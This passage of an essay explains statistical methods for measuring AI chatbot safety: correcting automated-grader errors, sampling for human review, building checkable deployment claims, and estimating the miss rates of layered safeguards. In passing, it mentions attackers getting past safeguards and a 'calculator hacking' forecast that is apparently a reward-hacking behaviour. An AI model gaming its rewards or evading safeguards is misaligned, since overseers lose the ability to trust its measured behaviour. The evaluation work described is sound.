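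For the chatbot, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate f from responses that people have labeled safe. Suppose they have 10,000 of these. The grader would flag 10 on average, but 7 or 13 would be unsurprising:

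| False alarms in 10,000 safe responses | Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected failures per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 13 | 0.13% | −2.3 |

A negative failure rate is impossible. Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at zero, which removes the impossible values but adds no information about the true rate. Their formula for the variance shows where the problem comes from:

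variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/n₁] ÷ (s − f)².

Here, n is the number of responses that the grader labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people have labeled. If the grader labels a full week of traffic and people have labeled 10,000 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones, nearly all the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false positives. The standard error is 3.5 in 10,000, or 3.5 times the failure rate, and running the grader on more traffic would barely reduce it.

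Estimating the chatbot's failure rate to within 50% by correcting for the grader's errors would take about 1.9 million human-labeled safe responses. Labeling about 150,000 random responses and ignoring the grader would give the same precision. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the corrected estimate needs fewer human labels only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.7 in 10,000. Lee and colleagues find that the correction helps most when the grader is accurate and the true rate is near 50%. They tested seven graders on a common outcome, which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

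Developers who only want to know whether the failure rate is below a limit face the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the grader's estimated errors to convert the limit into a flag rate. For the chatbot, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.109%, and a limit of 2 in 10,000 becomes 0.118%. Doubling the failure rate would therefore raise the number of flags by only 8%, and a rise in the grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.109% would have the same effect. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to one grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. A change that large is obvious, but a small change in a grader could easily be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

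### When error rates differ between models

Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works if failures are more common in the labeled examples than in real use. But it requires the grader's error rates to be the same in both, which is often doubtful.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders wrongly marked 12% to 16% of successful runs as failures among the shortest third of runs, and 52% to 82% among the longest third. A single false-positive rate would be badly wrong for an agent whose runs are longer than average, though these figures don't show that length alone caused the errors.

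Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to grader errors. Suppose a new version of the chatbot fails half as often as the old one, but its style raises the grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. If evaluators correct its results using the old false-positive rate, they will estimate 2.7 failures per 10,000 responses instead of 0.5, and the safer version will look almost three times as risky as the old one.

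*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real exam-question data. On biology questions, the gap between one grader's sensitivity and its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's errors separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same correction for all of them. Doing so gives up some of the savings from automatic grading.

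### From responses to sessions and users

False alarms accumulate over a conversation just as failures do. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn and independent errors, the grader would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, of ten-turn sessions. That is 25,000 of the chatbot's sessions a week, while at most 2,500 contain a real failure. Over a year, the grader would wrongly flag 73% of users at least once, while real failures would reach only 12% of users even if they were spread evenly.

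But graders often repeat their mistakes on similar text. If a user spends a session writing a crime novel, the grader may wrongly flag every turn. In the extreme case where it flags either all ten turns of a session or none, only 0.1% of sessions get a false alarm. The false-positive rate per turn is the same whether or not errors cluster like this, so evaluators can't calculate the rate per session from it and need people to label whole sessions.

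### What counts as a flag

A flag rate also depends on what the grader is supposed to flag. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that warns people about problems in chatbot responses. A language model audited the conversations of 45 frequent users for two weeks, looking for 14 kinds of problem. These ranged from dangerous biological information to flattery, overconfidence and possible factual errors. In the first week, when the warnings were hidden, the same 3,171 responses gave very different rates:

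| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Responses with a high-severity flag | 2.4% |
| Separate warnings per response, after merging repeats | 30.4% |
| Responses with any flag | 43.2% |
| Conversations with any flag | 64.4% |

The 43.2% is more than 4,000 times the invented chatbot's failure rate, but it mostly reflects a broad definition. Reading it as the share of dangerous responses would be badly misleading.

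It is also hard to tell how many of the flags were mistakes. On 100 test conversations, the auditing model agreed with the researchers about whether there was a problem 75% of the time, and a second person agreed with them 71% of the time. Of the warnings that participants in the field study rated, 67% were judged helpful, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because a warning can be helpful even if the response was fine. The share judged helpful ranged from 80% for warnings about relying on health or legal advice to 42% for those about human-like language.

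### Failures that the grader always misses

Reviewing the responses a grader flags can't reveal the failures it missed. Suppose half of the chatbot's failures are wrong drug doses, which the grader always misses, while it catches every other failure and raises no false alarms. The measured rate would be 0.5 failures per 10,000 responses, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.53 from a week of traffic. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The correction formula wouldn't help either if the human-labeled examples contained no dosing errors, because the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

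A second automatic grader may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two classifier-like models, which return probabilities without written reasoning. All five judged the same 5,003 human-labeled items. When one of the classifier-like models was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other classifier-like model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

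Most of these judgments concerned the quality of essays, dialogue and other answers, and mistakes in the human labels could explain part of the overlap. Still, agreement between two graders is weak evidence that both are right. A second grader is more useful for finding doubtful labels, where the two disagree. At MagicSchool, a second model failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags, which fits the team's later finding that most flags on its test cases were false.

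### Human review of flagged and unflagged responses

A better remedy is for people to review random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses. The estimated number of failures is then

flagged responses × share of reviewed flags that are real + unflagged responses × share of reviewed unflagged responses that are unsafe.

If people review 1,000 of the chatbot's 27,250 weekly flags and find that 83 are real failures, the estimate for all the flags is about 2,250 real failures, with a margin of error of about 470. A thousand labels are enough to correct for the false alarms because reviewers no longer need to know the false-positive rate among all safe responses.

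The missed failures are harder to count. The grader misses 250 a week, or about 1 in 100,000 unflagged responses. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged responses would contain none of them 90% of the time, and the upper 95% bound would then be about 7,500 missed failures a week. If the sample did contain one, the estimate would rise from zero to about 2,500. Reviewing unflagged responses this way can therefore reveal a high rate of missed failures but not a low one.

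Ameur and colleagues use a more general version of this method, which can combine many automatic labels with different chances of human review:

failure rate = average of [gᵢ + (Rᵢ/aᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)].

For response i, gᵢ is the failure probability predicted from the automatic label and other known features, and aᵢ is the chance of human review. Rᵢ is 1 if a person reviews the response and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is that person's label. A response with a 1 in 100 chance of review represents 100 responses, so any error found in it counts 100 times. Rᵢ/aᵢ averages 1, so the predictions cancel out on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor.

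In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same grader error rates left the estimates off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. Using random human review kept the bias below 0.3 points, but this method would need far more reviews to estimate rare failure rates than it did for these success rates.

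How evaluators choose responses for review matters a great deal. If they draw one random sample from all traffic, they can use a method called PPI++, which Fiedler describes as

failure rate = human-labeled rate + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample).

The number λ sets the grader's weight. With the chatbot's grader, even the best λ reduces the variance by only about 7%, because so few flagged responses are real failures. If the false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be about 81%. By contrast, under Ameur and colleagues' rule for dividing a review budget, people would check a flagged response about 90 times as often as an unflagged one, close to the split in the example above.

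Pinterest uses a separate model's risk score to decide what to sample. Dobi and colleagues give content a higher chance of selection if it has more views or a higher score, keep a small minimum chance for everything else, and correct the estimate for these unequal chances. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in their samples. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Such extreme weights make the estimate unreliable, as in importance sampling. The scores help find failures the grader missed only if the scoring model detects problems that the grader doesn't.

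All these methods treat human labels as correct. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of difficult mental health responses. If they were equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses and made their mistakes independently, each would be wrong in about 13% to 18% of cases. Reviewers would probably agree more often on ordinary responses, but if they wrongly marked even 1 in 1,000 safe responses as unsafe, a random sample of unflagged traffic would imply about 25,000 missed failures a week that never happened.

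Pinterest checks its grader against the majority vote of three people. If three reviewers each made that mistake at the same rate, but independently, a majority vote would reduce the 25,000 false failures to about 75. The reduction would be much smaller if they all misread the same ambiguous responses.

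## What a deployment-level safety claim must contain

Even with correct labels, a developer can report a result that nobody can check. Suppose the invented chatbot's developer randomly samples 100,000 responses from one week, finds 10 unsafe ones, and announces that 99.99% of responses were safe. The figure is accurate for the sample, but readers can't tell what "safe" means, whether the figure applies to future use, or what result would prove the claim wrong.

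### The parts of a checkable claim

A full claim about the chatbot could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Advice that breaks a published policy, in the judgment of at least two of three trained reviewers |
| Unit | One response |
| Population | All users of the consumer app |
| Period | The four weeks after the sampled week |
| Volume | About 100 million responses |
| Bound | At most 2 in 10,000 responses are unsafe |
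| Confidence | 95%, allowing only for sampling error |
| Assumptions | The model, system prompt, filters and traffic mix stay the same |
| Refuting observation | 29 or more unsafe responses in a new random sample of 100,000 from those four weeks |

The last row makes the claim testable. If 2 in 10,000 responses were unsafe, the new sample would contain 20 unsafe responses on average, and 29 or more only about 3% of the time. If 4 in 10,000 were unsafe, the sample would contain 29 or more about 97% of the time. The check works even if failures cluster among a few users, because the developer draws responses at random from everything the chatbot wrote in those weeks.

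The 95% covers only bad luck in the original sample, not the chance that an update or a new school term changes the failure rate. The claim should list that risk under its assumptions, where readers can question it.

Safety benchmarks often leave out several of these parts. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined specify which risks they cover, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Almost all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer.

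In *RADE* (2026), Abbas, Hassani and Awad propose a "deployment profile" that supplies some of the missing parts by describing the expected requests, the human oversight available and the highest tolerable probability of each critical type of failure. A system has to meet all these limits before anyone compares its costs and benefits, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for exceeding one. However, the limits apply to single requests. A limit of 1 in a million would still allow the chatbot 25 failures a week, or 1,300 a year, so the profile also needs to specify the number of requests and the time period.

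Regulators particularly need claims that they can check in advance. A company that distrusts a test can run a pilot. As the Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a regulator can't run pilots in the same way, so it relies more on evidence that others can compare and contest before a system is in use.

### What one sample can support

The same 10 unsafe responses support some claims about the chatbot but not others:

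| Claim | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| 99.99% of the sampled responses were safe | Yes |
| 1,200 to 4,600 responses were unsafe that week | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| Next week will have a similar number | Only if the chatbot and its traffic stay the same |
| 0.005% to 0.18% of sessions that week contained an unsafe response | Yes, with 95% confidence |
| About 50 to 4,600 users received one that week | Yes, with 95% confidence |
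| 99.99% of users received only safe responses that week | No. The share could be as low as 99.54% |
| At most 1% of users will receive an unsafe response in a year | No. This requires data on whether the same users are affected each week |
| No query has a risk above 1% | No. This requires repeated responses to the same query |
| The chatbot will never cause a catastrophe | No |

The ranges for sessions and users are wide because the sample doesn't show how failures cluster. The developer could narrow the range for sessions without labeling more responses by having reviewers read 10,000 complete ten-turn sessions instead of 100,000 scattered responses. Reviewers would expect to find one failed session if failures clustered completely and ten if they were spread out. The estimate for responses would become less precise if failures clustered, so the best sample depends on which claim matters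 most.

### Joining claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three common arguments for advanced AI: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each argument combines several smaller claims, and their units must match at every step.

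For example, the chatbot's developer could argue as follows:

1. At most 2 in 10,000 responses are unsafe.
2. The chatbot gives 25 million responses a week.
3. It therefore gives at most 5,000 unsafe responses a week.
4. Every affected user receives at least one of these, so at most 5,000 users are affected each week.

This argument is valid regardless of how the failures cluster. But 5,000 is 0.5% of the chatbot's 1 million users, so we can't conclude that 99.98% of users receive only safe responses. We also can't conclude that at most 5,000 users are affected in a year, because different people could be affected each week.

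The argument also can't show that at most 5,000 people come to harm, because that would require assuming that only responses marked unsafe cause harm. This assumption is false for the person with OCD whose compulsions grow through repeated reassurance, even though each response is harmless on its own. The assumption also leaves out harm to people who never use the chatbot. A conclusion about harm to people therefore needs evidence of what happens to them.

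Combining claims also reduces confidence. If an argument depends on four measured limits, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold may be only 80%. To guarantee 95% confidence overall, each limit needs 98.75% confidence.

Yu and colleagues take the first step from a benchmark towards real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat. Claude 3 Sonnet failed to refuse 17.4% of sexual requests and 15.3% of requests about violence or extremism. Sexual requests are much more common, so the estimates per 100,000 queries are 1,032 failures to refuse for sexual requests and 121 for violence or extremism. Like any reweighting, this assumes that real requests resemble those in the test.

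The weighting can also change which model looks safer. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of requests across the whole benchmark, slightly more than Claude 3 Haiku's 82.7%. But the estimates for the four types of content in the example add up to about 2,000 harmful responses per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,280 for Haiku.

A longer calculation in the same appendix goes from failed responses to money. It estimates what copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day:

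| Step | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes the model violate copyright | 0.6% | Test requests to GPT-4 Turbo |
| A query contains a jailbreak | 1% | WildChat queries |
| A violation leads to a lawsuit | 0.2% | US lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Queries in a year | 3.65 million | Assumed platform size |
| Damages | $31,591 | Typical award in 202 US cases |

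Multiplying these gives about 220 violations, 0.4 lawsuits and $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each step to a power or half-power of ten and get about $10,000. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and encourage others to substitute their own values.

Some of the steps cover different sets of cases. A takedown notice asks a website to remove material, but a violation in a private chat may never lead to a notice, so the lawsuit rate could be quite different. The damages come only from cases that ended in an award, while the previous step includes all lawsuits filed. The typical award is also much lower than the average, because a few awards are very large. If awards roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about 13 times the typical award and the expected cost is closer to $180,000, so an error in one step can outweigh all the rounding.

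### Safeguards in layers

Many safety cases depend on several safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse, a filter on users' messages and another on responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this approach, known as defence in depth, a core principle of risk management. It also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. It's tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 0.01% get past both. In general, if the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between misses on the same inputs is ρ, then

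joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to show that multiplying is correct only when ρ is zero. For the two filters, it gives:

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Attacks that both filters miss | Out of 100,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
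| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate. The second filter helps at every correlation in the table except 1, at which both filters miss exactly the same attacks.

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters work separately. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard to recognise, and each filter independently misses a tenth of these but catches all the easier attacks. Each filter's overall miss rate is 1%, but 0.1% of attacks get past both, ten times what multiplying the overall rates would give. A shared cause, such as an outage that disables both filters, would let more attacks through.

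Independence also takes a lot of testing to establish. About 300 attacks without a miss are enough to show that one filter's miss rate is below 1%, so testing two filters separately takes about 600. Showing directly that their joint miss rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss. A developer who runs only the 600 attacks and multiplies the two rates is relying on an assumption of independence instead of running the other 29,400.

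Attacking two safeguards separately shows whether the same harmful requests can get past both, but not whether the same prompt can, because attackers change their prompts to suit each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also attacking the assembled system, since one layer may change what the next one receives.

They tested this with seven safeguards on two open-weight models. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, combining the separate results gave a lower attack success rate than the assembled system had. The estimate from separate tests was also too low for refusals of harmless requests, at 60% when the system refused 83%. Miss rates also depended on the attack. One safeguard let through 3% of one kind of automated attack and 19% of another, so a reported miss rate must specify the attacker as well as the unit.

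Developers can sometimes combine separate tests without multiplying probabilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures how long expert testers take to get around a system's safeguards. Repeatedly banning the testers' accounts would make the results erratic, so in the main test they only receive a notice when they would have been banned, and time is added to their score. A second test determines how much time to add. This method avoids assuming that safeguards fail independently, but it requires bans to delay real attackers about as much as they delay the testers.

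### Reporting results for the whole system

It is easy to mistake a result about one component for a result about the whole system. *SentryBench* (2026) tests AI agents for public-safety work, such as handling emergencies. In one test, no attack on GPT-5 succeeded, but a content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform had blocked 11 to 15 of the attack prompts in each condition before they reached the model. The 0% is therefore based on as few as 12 attempts, which leaves an upper 95% bound of 22% on the attack success rate for GPT-5 itself. The filter also blocked some genuine emergencies, a failure that testing GPT-5 alone would miss.

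*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes how a developer can credit the wrong safeguard. The study tested assistants for biology, where the same knowledge can serve research or weapons. When it separated the effects of each safeguard, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 percentage points of the system's improvement in distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. Two added controls that had seemed to help accounted for −4.3 and 0.0 points. The study concludes that evaluators should test the whole path through which users reach a model, not a named safeguard.

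That path can also block too many harmless requests. In further tests, the upper bounds on the share blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, more than double the study's limit of 20%. A higher score for catching harmful requests therefore doesn't show on its own that a deployment has improved.

The objection extends beyond safeguards. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, note that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs on fixed inputs. Stanford HAI similarly warns in a policy brief that people often treat benchmark scores as a substitute for real-world performance without enough evidence that the two are linked. Such scores can still help compare models or find faults, but they mislead when a developer presents them as results for a product.

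Gringras proposes a scorecard that includes the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine that here means the average number of uses for each additional failure. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers. The scorecard also records whether the researchers registered their plan in advance, hid the test conditions from assessors and cross-checked the results.

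The number needed to harm still depends on the unit, such as responses or users per week. If an update raised the invented chatbot's failure rate from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000 responses, it would cause one extra failure per 20,000 responses. If failures were spread evenly, about one extra user in 800 would be affected each week.

### What developers publish

OpenAI reports safety results in several units. Its hard-prompt scores are shares of test responses, its deployment simulations predict failures per 100,000 turns, and its October 2025 figures on distress are shares of messages and of weekly users. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude counts conversations. Even if the behaviours were the same, we couldn't compare 35 failures per 100,000 turns with 76 per 100,000 conversations without knowing how long the conversations were and how failures clustered.

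OpenAI's forecasts are closer to a full claim than most published results because each names a behaviour, a unit and a deployment. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts after release, but it later changed its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulation until the check is complete.

Companies' general safety policies are much less specific. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it set limits using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

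These scores involve judgment, and they describe the documents rather than what the companies do. Vague wording still matters in practice, because California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and this is harder to decide when a framework has no measurable limits.

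### Putting numbers on events nobody has seen

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should state the highest risk they will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Outsiders can then judge whether the limit is too high and notice if a company later weakens it. For example, the developer could accept at most a 5% chance per year that the chatbot leaks a particular dangerous recipe.

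That limit is clear but practically impossible to verify by testing. If leaks are independent, the limit allows about 1 leak in 25 billion responses. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 76 billion tests without a leak, as many responses as the chatbot gives in nearly 60 years. Any precise estimate would therefore rest mostly on assumptions.

Critics worry that such numbers give false assurance. Yu and colleagues describe Roel Dobbe's argument that probabilistic risk assessment may be unsuitable for AI because failures arise from complex interactions between people and technology, not just from random component faults. They also cite a risk scale whose probabilities go down to 1 in a trillion. If these probabilities were per response, the chatbot would take about 770 years to produce a trillion responses.

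Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields treat risk estimates as approximate and incomplete. They use them to compare orders of magnitude and to find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. This argument defends the use of rough estimates well, but it gives weaker support for any particular margin. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so a tenfold margin wouldn't have covered the error.

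A safety claim without numbers is still uncertain. Yu and colleagues cite a related warning that safety cases can't replace risk modelling, because they aren't designed to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. Even if a developer gives a carefully structured argument that severe harm is "unlikely", readers may disagree about whether that means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

Developers can reduce the risk of false precision by marking each number as measured, calculated or assumed. For the recipe, the measured result might be no leaks in 75 million independent tests. The calculated result would be a 95% upper bound of one expected leak a week. Meeting the 5% yearly limit would require assuming that the true rate is about 1,000 times lower than the tests can show, and the developer would have to justify that assumption.

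If such a limit were correct, there would be at most a 5% chance of any leak in the first year after release, so one confirmed leak would be strong evidence against it. A year without a known leak would be much weaker evidence for it, especially if nobody was checking for leaks.
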